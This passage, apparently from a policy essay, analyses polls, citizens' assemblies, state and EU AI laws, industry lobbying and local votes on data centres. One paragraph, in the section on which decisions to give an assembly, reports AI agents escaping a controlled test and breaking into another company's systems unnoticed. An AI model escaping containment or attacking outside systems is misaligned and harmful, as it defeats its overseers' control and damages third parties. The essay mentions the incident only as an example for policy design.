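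Party conflict helped end carbon taxes in Australia and Canada, but it has not yet divided people as sharply over AI. Democrats and Republicans differ by 22 percentage points on the pace of AI, whereas Liberal and Conservative supporters in Ontario differed by 43 points on carbon pricing. Neither American party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. A limit on AI could therefore win support from both parties' voters, but either party could still take up AI as a cause, and many voters might then adopt their party's position.

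People who want stricter rules don't necessarily want limits on how powerful AI becomes. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, a larger share than said the same of foreign competition or illegal immigration. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52% of adults worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own. A law on layoffs or fraud might satisfy much of this demand without slowing AI training.

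### Safety against innovation in seven countries

Polls that ask one question at a time don't make people choose between the things they want. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between packages of randomly varied features, so researchers can work out which features influenced the choice. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

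Participants compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal had three features:

- It aimed either to promote innovation or to protect public safety.
- It gave authority either to governments or to technology companies.
- It applied either nationally or internationally.

Participants chose between two proposals at a time and rated each from 1 to 7. The proposal's aim affected their choices most. They chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first (roughly 56% against 44%). Government authority and international rules each increased how often a proposal was chosen by only about 3 points.

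The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because in about half the pairs both proposals would have had the same aim. Participants choosing within those pairs had no way to favour safety, so each proposal won half the time. If p is the share who chose safety when the two proposals differed, then

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × p ≈ 56%

and p is about 62%. So about three people in five chose safety over innovation, a clear majority but a smaller one than in most polls.

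The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China it was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). People in five of the countries preferred international rules to national ones, but Chinese participants preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. A global limit on AI would depend most on China and the United States. People with high incomes, degrees and managerial or professional jobs cared less about safety than everyone else, though they still put it first. Most legislators, regulators and AI executives come from that group.

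Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to comply with rules that match their preferences, but their experiment measured only the preferences. Participants also didn't have to give up anything specific for safety. On average, they rated even the less popular options above the middle of the scale, which suggests that people like the idea of regulation almost regardless of what it contains.

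Researchers disagree about whether trust in government affects public support for limits on AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and support for regulating AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 American survey that asked about stronger measures, including slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. People who trusted the government were more likely to support these measures, and people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. One possible explanation is that almost anyone can agree that AI "requires regulation", while a ban gives officials real power. If so, distrust would reduce support for costly limits in particular. In AP-NORC's poll, only 31% of Americans approved of how Trump was handling AI, and his administration would have to enforce any federal limit adopted soon.

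### When the question mentions a cost

The clearest sign that support weakens comes from a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, taken online on September 13–15, 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%. When asked to choose, 48% said AI was already "good enough" and companies should pause to reduce the risk, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits. So at least 15% of respondents saw a moderate or greater risk to humanity's survival but did not choose a pause.

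Harris and Trump voters differed more on whether to pause AI development than on how risky AI is. Of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. Harris voters favoured a pause over continued development by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters favoured it by only 44% to 40% (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

People could choose that pause without giving up anything they already had, because the question stated that existing AI was good enough. The same poll asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that respondents were split on this, and that many, particularly Trump voters, gave priority to keeping the American lead.

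A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults a few days later seems to contradict this. Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reports that 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. But respondents could choose safety while expecting the country to stay ahead anyway, whereas Politico's question made the possible loss explicit. In the Fox News poll described in Balara (2025), *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten voters chose caution over staying ahead of countries like China, but that question also didn't specify that caution would mean falling behind.

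| Poll | What people chose between | For caution | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Supporting or opposing independent safety standards, even if they slow AI development | 86% | 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Safe and responsible AI, or staying ahead of the rest of the world | 73% | 23% |
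| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% | 13% |
| Politico, September 2026 | A pause because AI is good enough, or continuing for the benefits | 48% | 31% |

The polls differ in their samples and wording, so the table can't show how much of the decline comes from mentioning a cost. In one poll, 55% liked a slowdown and only 13% disliked it, but almost a third were unsure or did not answer. An AI company with money for advertising would target that group first.

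Many Americans want AI companies to slow down or stop but also want to stay ahead of China, and these goals may not be compatible. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In the same poll, 69% said it was important to stay ahead of China, as Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports. At least 46% (77 + 69 − 100) must therefore hold both views. These people would probably support a limit until somebody persuaded them that China was catching up, and the pollsters did not ask which goal they would then give up.

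Support for a ban shrinks when people can choose something milder. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, in which 57% of voters supported banning new data centres in their area. Support for the ban fell to 38% when safety standards were offered as an alternative, and only 6% wanted data centres with no AI rules. The group has an interest in showing that voters want its preferred policy, but the pattern is plausible. Opponents of a strict AI limit could exploit it by proposing weaker standards instead of defending the status quo.

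The same survey asked about federal preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws. Only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, half would let states act until Congress passed its own rules, and 20% would let states keep their rules indefinitely. Voters seem clearer about wanting rules than about who should write them. Fox News' pollsters found little agreement on who should do so in December 2025, and Frazier considers the question still open.

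### Support, willingness to pay and salience

Support is the side a person takes when a pollster asks about a limit on AI. Willingness to pay is the largest loss the person would accept to have that limit. Neither shows whether the issue is salient enough to change the person's vote.

A supporter of a pause might be willing to wait a year for a better chatbot but not to lose her job or pay more for electricity. Survey questions that mention slower development or a lost lead don't specify how large the loss would be, so they are weak measures of what people would give up. Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer's carbon tax experiment was better because it varied the tax rate and whether other countries joined. Researchers could do the same for AI by adding features to Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals, such as a pause of one year or five, higher prices for AI services, or China's refusal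 to take part. They could then estimate the point at which a proposal loses majority support.

Salience is easier to measure, and for AI it has been low. Blue Rose Research (2026), a political research firm, surveyed 8,559 people in January 2026. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, though its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the past year. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues they said they cared about. The poll was done for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had spent heavily to defeat. His group would have liked AI to rank high, so the low ranking is more believable than the poll's other main finding, that voters want the public rather than Silicon Valley billionaires to decide AI's future. The wording of that question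 encouraged people to choose the public.

People can fear an AI catastrophe without ranking AI as an important issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that *The Argument* magazine ran between May 29 and June 3, 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Since 25% of voters expected extinction but did not choose AI, only about 2% did both. So about 7% of the people who expected extinction made AI a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else. These shares are rough because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have had very little effect on people's priorities. Some may say that extinction is likely without quite believing it, and others may believe it but think that no politician can prevent it.

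AI regulation appears much more pressing when polls ask about it directly than when they ask people to rank issues. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of voters in a May 2026 Fox News poll said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. A person can call ten issues urgent, but a ranking makes them choose between issues, as they do in an election.

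A candidate could gain votes by opposing limits on AI even if most voters think AI is moving too fast. Suppose 1,000 voters divide as they did in AP-NORC's poll, with 640 saying AI is moving too fast and 80 saying it is moving too slowly. In this example, with invented figures, 5% of the first group would change their vote over AI, and 50% of the second group would, because many in the second group work in the industry or invest in it. A candidate who opposes limits would then lose 32 votes and gain 40. If 10% of the first group would change their vote, the same candidate would lose 64 votes and gain 40. Gains and losses are equal at 6.25%. This ignores campaign money from AI companies, which would raise that threshold.

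A disaster or scandal could cause such a rise in public attention to AI, and the rise may already have begun. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. By October, according to Claims Journal, many candidates in both parties were campaigning against the expansion of AI. But the Swedish and Swiss votes on nuclear power suggest that attention fades again, and a limit on AI would have to survive the years when AI ranked lower among voters' concerns.

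### Data centres as the visible cost

Data centres seem to have moved candidates more than any other issue. Residents can see and hear them, and many blame them for higher electricity prices. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% of adults said they would oppose a new one in their community, up from 65% in March. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56% of voters wanted to limit data centre construction, including 69% of Democrats, 55% of independents and 43% of Republicans, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

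Blocking a data centre spares a few thousand neighbours an obvious nuisance, whereas a pause on training gives each person a small benefit they can't see. The neighbours therefore have a reason to organise, as the Swiss farmers who defended the moratorium on GM crops did, and they might keep at it for years. Since companies need data centres to train more powerful models, local opposition could slow AI down even though the neighbours' reasons have little to do with catastrophe.

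Local opposition to data centres would be a crude safety limit. Companies could build in another state or abroad. They could also buy off opponents with cheaper electricity, as suggested by the AI Policy Institute's finding that many people would settle for an alternative. The same data centre can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model, and neighbours have no reason to treat the two uses differently.

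### What people say after they deliberate

Most people answer a pollster without having heard the case against their view. Participants in deliberative polls and assemblies do hear it, so these methods might show whether support for limits on AI would survive a campaign against them. What they show depends heavily on who commissions them and the questions participants are given.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run two forums with Meta in which 1,500 people from six countries, including Brazil, Germany and India, discussed chatbots and AI agents. Siu, who helps run the lab, writes in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that participants were open to various uses of chatbots as long as people were properly informed. So they tended to attach conditions to AI rather than reject it. But as a company that sells chatbots, Meta had little reason to ask whether anyone should build much more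 powerful ones, and it was free to ignore participants' answers.

In 2025 the lab announced another forum, on AI agents, with Cohere, DoorDash, Oracle, PayPal, Meta and Microsoft. Its aims included helping the companies build trust with users. Siu thinks voluntary experiments are not enough and wants policymakers to give companies incentives to consult the public.

Governments have asked broader questions. While Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, it convened a citizens' panel of about 60 people, chosen by lottery, to discuss what the EU should do about AI. The panel first met in February 2024, two months after EU negotiators had agreed the text of the AI Act, the union's main law on AI, so it came too late to influence that law. *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Verhulst and Chwalisz, 2025) argues for such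 panels but says only that Belgium "attempted" to shape policy this way.

Snohomish County in Washington State asked a narrower question, how its own government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 residents chosen by lottery met over three weekends in 2026 and discussed bias, accuracy, transparency, the environmental effects of data centres and how AI could improve county services. They spent about 25 hours each on the work and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations by strong consensus. The assembly has a better chance of influence than most because it advised the government that would carry out its recommendations. But even if the county adopted all 35, AI companies would lose at most a few contracts.

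In November 2023, the British nonprofit Connected by Data gathered about a dozen members of the public alongside the government's international summit on frontier AI, the most powerful systems. The group followed events around the summit and then asked for, among other things, a global body to govern AI. The government had not commissioned the group and did not have to respond. Connected by Data is now the interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI, which in July 2026 sent recommendations for including citizens in the next round of the United Nations' talks on AI governance.

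| Process | Who commissioned it | What it discussed | Could the commissioner limit frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forums | Meta | Chatbots and AI agents | Only Meta's own models |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | Belgian government | AI policy in the EU | Only with other EU members |
| British panel, 2023 | A nonprofit | The frontier AI summit | No |
| Engaged California, 2026 | State governor | Priorities for AI policy | Within the state, if legislators agreed |
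| Snohomish County, 2026 | County government | The county's use of AI | No |

The bodies that can easily carry out an assembly's advice have mostly asked assemblies about AI they buy or sell. Verhulst and Chwalisz consider local assemblies more promising than global ones. They point out that no public authority could enforce a global assembly's decisions, and that a global citizens' assembly on climate produced seven broad, one-sentence statements whose effect is hard to find. They also argue that people trust a process more when they can see it influence decisions nearby. Their argument is convincing for hospitals and schools, but not for a limit on training, because a city that banned training would only move the work elsewhere. Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang's proposed global assembly on the pace of AI would ask the right question, but no one would be bound to act on the answer.

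It is also unclear whether learning more about AI would make the public more or less supportive of limits on it. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more in favour of regulating it. Participants in Meta's forums, who had just learned about AI, welcomed many uses of it. These findings are compatible, because someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still want an inspector to test the next model. A deliberative poll on a pause would measure directly how opinion changes, but it would be no more informative than an ordinary poll unless its briefing covered both the drawbacks of a pause and what China might do.

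### Which decisions to give an assembly

Some advocates would limit assemblies to setting the acceptable level of risk before a crisis and reviewing afterwards whether officials stayed within it. They would leave the diagnosis of technical failures to specialists, partly because the details could help an attacker.

An incident from summer 2026 shows how this might work. A swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and neither company noticed at first. An assembly could have decided in advance that any model that attacks outside systems must stay offline until an independent body has explained the attack. Security engineers would have traced and stopped it. Months later, the assembly could have asked whether OpenAI had reported the attack quickly enough and whether regulators had enforced the rule.

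The first job is the hard part because the effect of a risk limit depends on technical estimates. Suppose an assembly decides that society should accept no more than a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity in that time above 10%, so by his estimate the rule would require drastic limits. If a sceptic's estimate of 0.1% were used instead, companies could carry on as they were. Whoever chose the estimator would in effect decide the policy, and a company would much rather dispute estimates before a technical committee than oppose the public's limit.

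An assembly could reduce this problem by deciding whether developers must show that a system is safe before they build it, or the government must show that it is dangerous before stopping them. This is mostly a question about values, since it concerns which mistake is worse, and members don't have to choose a number to answer it. The Future of Life Institute's call for a ban until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe puts the burden of proof on developers. So did the 30% of Americans who told Quinnipiac that companies should stop until their systems' safety could be evaluated. Most of the others wanted companies to slow down, which leaves open who would have the burden of proof.

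Ordinary people can judge some technical matters. Juries decide complicated fraud and patent cases after hearing experts from both sides. They do so slowly and after the event, as an assembly reviewing AI restrictions would. To see the evidence, assembly members would have to read confidential material, as jurors and some parliamentary committees do. AI companies redact much of what they show even to professional evaluators, and they could reasonably fear leaks from a large group of strangers.

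Regular reviews by a citizens' assembly could do more to make a limit last than the assembly's original decision. An assembly that sets a limit and then disbands leaves nobody to defend it, while one that met every year to check the limit would have a reason to notice exemptions and staff cuts. Its meetings could also put AI back in the news from time to time, when Pepper Culpepper's theory predicts that companies would otherwise win quietly. Paris, Brussels and the German-speaking region of Belgium already have permanent citizens' assemblies. A government that disliked the reviews could still abolish the assembly, cut its budget or stop responding to it, and voters who rank AI last of 13 issues might allow this.

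## AI safety laws under industry pressure

No citizens' assembly recommended the AI laws that American states and the European Union adopted between 2024 and 2026, and no referendum approved them. In most polls, the public favoured these laws, while large companies lobbied against many of them. Their record therefore shows what popular support can achieve without a deliberative mandate. Americans also voted directly on data centres in 2026, which allows a rough comparison.

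### A veto in California and a milder law a year later

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage, to be able to shut their models down, and to hire outside auditors every year.

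Poll results on the bill varied with who paid for the poll. The AI Policy Institute, which supported the bill, found that support among Californians rose from 59% in July to 70% in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28% in favour and 46% against after asking a question that warned of fines for small start-ups and jobs leaving the state. That wording makes the result a poor measure of opinion, but it gives some idea of how support might have held up under a campaign against the bill.

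OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Elon Musk supported it. Wiener amended the bill to remove a planned regulator and to bar the attorney general from seeking penalties before a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Anthropic, which had asked for many of these changes, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

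Both chambers passed SB 1047 easily, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of their use, and he pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. The legislature did not try to override the veto, and it has not overridden one since 1979. Newsom could safely ignore the polls, because few Californians would have chosen a governor based on this issue and he could not run for a third term.

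Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based much of his next bill, SB 53, on their report. SB 53 makes developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns. Wiener left out the earlier bill's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down and its liability for failing to take reasonable care. He also removed a requirement for outside audits shortly before the final vote.

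OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that followed European or federal rules as complying with California's, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after vetoing Wiener's earlier one. In a Gallup survey published that autumn, 80% of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Public support was probably similar for both bills, so Newsom more likely signed the second because it cost companies less. SB 53 is useful, but it is not a costly restriction, because the leading developers already published safety frameworks and nothing in the law can stop them from releasing a model.

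### New York gives up a ban and Illinois keeps audits

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or injuries or $1 billion of damage. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The vote was 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Supporters cited a poll in which more than 80% of New Yorkers backed the bill.

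Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to sign the bill, and technology companies and their trade groups used the time to lobby her. At one point she proposed replacing nearly the whole text with California's. In December 2025 she signed the bill on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million and exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Both chambers had passed the original with more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but they accepted her changes.

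New York's law is still stricter than California's in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them. The state has opened registration for developers, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, a requirement that California had dropped. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and the audits begin in 2028. Voters cared more about AI when the law was signed than they had in 2025, but companies may also have been growing more willing to accept outside scrutiny, since Anthropic and OpenAI promised to open up to evaluators two months after the signing. An audit costs a large developer little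 and does not by itself stop a release, so the law adds to what companies must disclose without limiting what they may build.

### Europe delays the rules that many companies would have to follow

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. In an EU survey published in February 2025, 84% of Europeans thought that AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency.

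Companies had tried to weaken the EU AI Act before it passed. Start-ups such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied hard, and in late 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves. Negotiators rejected the proposal but reserved the heaviest duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

In July 2025, more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the parts of the EU AI Act that had not yet taken effect. The European Commission proposed a delay that November. In 2026, governments and the European Parliament agreed to postpone the rules on high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules on AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2028. Officials correctly said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, but the companies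 also had their own reasons to welcome more time.

The duties on developers of the most powerful models began on schedule in August 2025, while rules that fall on thousands of firms were delayed. Mancur Olson's theory would suggest the opposite, because the duties fall on a handful of very rich companies, and small groups can organize more easily. But most of these companies are American, and European politicians had less reason to protect them than to protect employers at home. The duties were also fairly cheap to comply with. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code on how to meet them, although Meta refused.

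Few voters noticed that the agreement delayed the high-risk rules, but public anger helped to add a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. A few months earlier, users of Musk's chatbot Grok had caused a scandal by making such images, and few companies wanted to defend the images.

### The attempt to override the states

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed, by 215 votes to 214, a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies supported this ban because they did not want to follow 50 different sets of rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed it. In a YouGov survey for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, 57% of voters opposed the ban and 19% supported it.

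The most effective opponents were officials who would have lost power. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress against the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor, and then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

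The margin of the removal vote exaggerates how much senators disliked preemption, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he knew he would lose. Public opinion probably mattered less than opposition from attorneys general and governors. They were a small, organised group with much to lose, the kind Olson's theory expects to have influence, and this time their interest matched that of the public majority.

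Supporters of preemption failed again that winter, when they tried to add it to the annual defence bill. On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he still needed Congress. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) described him as still pushing for a federal framework in August 2026. The states' laws have survived so far, but Congress could override all of them with a single act.

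### Money for and against Alex Bores

AI investors also tried to influence congressional elections. In August 2025 they launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network favors light regulation and a single set of national rules. It started with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the money was meant to block state rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them.

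Anthropic paid for much of the opposition. In February it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which opposes freezing state laws unless adequate federal safeguards replace them (WYSU, 2026). By late June, groups favouring regulation had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, compared with $22 million by groups favouring fewer rules (Fortune, 2026). The public's side had a rich company behind it, whereas Olson expected a disorganised public to face the companies that a rule would restrain. Molly White, an independent researcher, told WYSU that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

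The two networks opposed each other in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Bores was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Their combined spending of about $23 million was 29% of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on all 68 House and Senate seats they tried to influence. One of Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir, although NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* lists Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale among the network's donors. Leading the Future presumably expected to gain little by telling New York Democrats that Bores wanted to regulate AI.

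Bores came second to Micah Lasher, but the result is weak evidence that the industry's money worked. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and a super PAC funded by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him, as NOTUS reports. Leading the Future's best-known critic lost, but Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warned against reading his win as a sign that candidates would now avoid the subject. Still, state legislators considering sponsoring the next bill will remember the $8 million spent against Bores.

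### The November midterms

Before the general election, an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries and one had lost, while two primaries were still undecided. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and all except Bores had won.

Super PAC win rates are easy to inflate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs spread small sums across races that their candidates were bound to win. The super PACs' candidates won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future appears to have done something similar, since it spent most of its roughly $10 million in the general election on safe seats.

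Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, the most it spent on any competitive race. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". By the end of the campaign, the network had just over $20 million left. Sam Altman had admitted in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

According to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), crypto and AI super PACs together spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. This record mostly reflects crypto's spending, which made up about $170 million of the two industries' $250 million and included $64 million on a single Senate race in Ohio.

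Voters also did not clearly choose the companies that favour regulation over those that don't. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, which suggests that the year's swing to the Democrats mattered more than AI money. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress. But voters had many other reasons to turn against the president's party, and AI ranked low among the issues they cared about. Still, the results show that a politician can oppose the AI industry in a competitive race and win, which might make others less afraid of its money.

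### Federal action without a federal law

The most costly restriction on a frontier developer in 2026 came from export controls, not from any of these laws. In June Trump signed an order for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out licensing. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now face licensing in practice.

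These restrictions did not depend on public support. Congress had already given officials power over exports, so they could impose the restrictions within days and lift them just as quickly. The withdrawal lasted 19 days. The public also had little way to judge the system. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. A later president could tighten or drop these controls without asking anyone, and companies can lobby privately for exceptions.

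On September 29, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six of the companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The accord would bring outside audits to companies across the country before Illinois requires them, but a company that broke its commitments would not be breaking the law.

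Anthropic had meanwhile drafted its own bill, which it circulated in Congress until Politico published the text on October 16 (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic admitted that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. So although the company had paid to defend state laws from preemption, it was prepared to give up some of them for a federal law it could accept.

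The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed in September would cost companies far more than any AI safety law that has passed. Polls suggest many voters would like at least a pause, but the bill has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill's list of "precursor" traits would cover systems already in use. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Democratic majorities could bring the narrower ban to a vote, but Trump could veto it, and an override would need two-thirds of both houses.

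### Votes on data centres

Direct votes went much worse for the industry. In June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, became the first in the United States to ban data centres by popular vote, according to GovTech's *These SoCal Residents Are Nation's First to Ban Data Centers* (2026). The ban passed 86% to 14% and stopped at least one project that was nearly ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). Only another popular vote can reverse it.

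On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 more local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that citizens started more than half of the measures and that 77% of voters sided against data centres. Voters' concerns included energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI, according to Betz's *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026). An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that people raised utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door.

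These towns are not typical of the country, because citizens petition for a vote where a project has angered them and where they expect to win. Officials also stopped some votes from taking place. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes three cases from early 2026:

- In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that the city's tax incentives for a data centre were not open to a referendum.
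- In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land.
- In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed the ordinance that residents were petitioning against, so there was nothing left to vote on. The mayor pointed out that the council could pass it again at its next meeting.

In Port Washington, Wisconsin, a public vote on data centre subsidies has survived a legal challenge but does not affect the project that prompted it. Residents were angry that the city had created a special tax district to help pay for a $15 billion data centre campus. In April 2026 they voted by 2,710 to 1,371 to require a referendum on any future district worth more than $10 million. Business groups had sued in January to keep the measure off the ballot. A judge dismissed their case in October, though they may appeal (Schulz, 2026, *Judge Dismisses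 Suit Opposing Port Washington Residents New Power*). The month before, a judge had also upheld the incentives for the campus (Schulz, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Challenge To Port Washington Data Center Subsidy*). Swiss voters also restricted only future projects when they banned new reactors and kept the old ones, but they did so deliberately, while Port Washington's voters acted too late to stop the campus incentives.

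Local bans also send projects elsewhere, as the business groups that sued Port Washington warned. Opponents of data centres in the San Gabriel Valley, which includes Monterey Park, now face the City of Industry, a neighbouring municipality with thousands of businesses and fewer than 300 residents. LAist's *San Gabriel Valley residents fighting data centers hit a 12-mile-long snag* (2026) describes its government as "seemingly unaccountable to surrounding residents". A statewide ban would be harder to avoid. Campaigners in Ohio proposed one on data centres using more than 25 megawatts, but they needed 413,487 valid signatures by July, and the 41 measures in November were all local.

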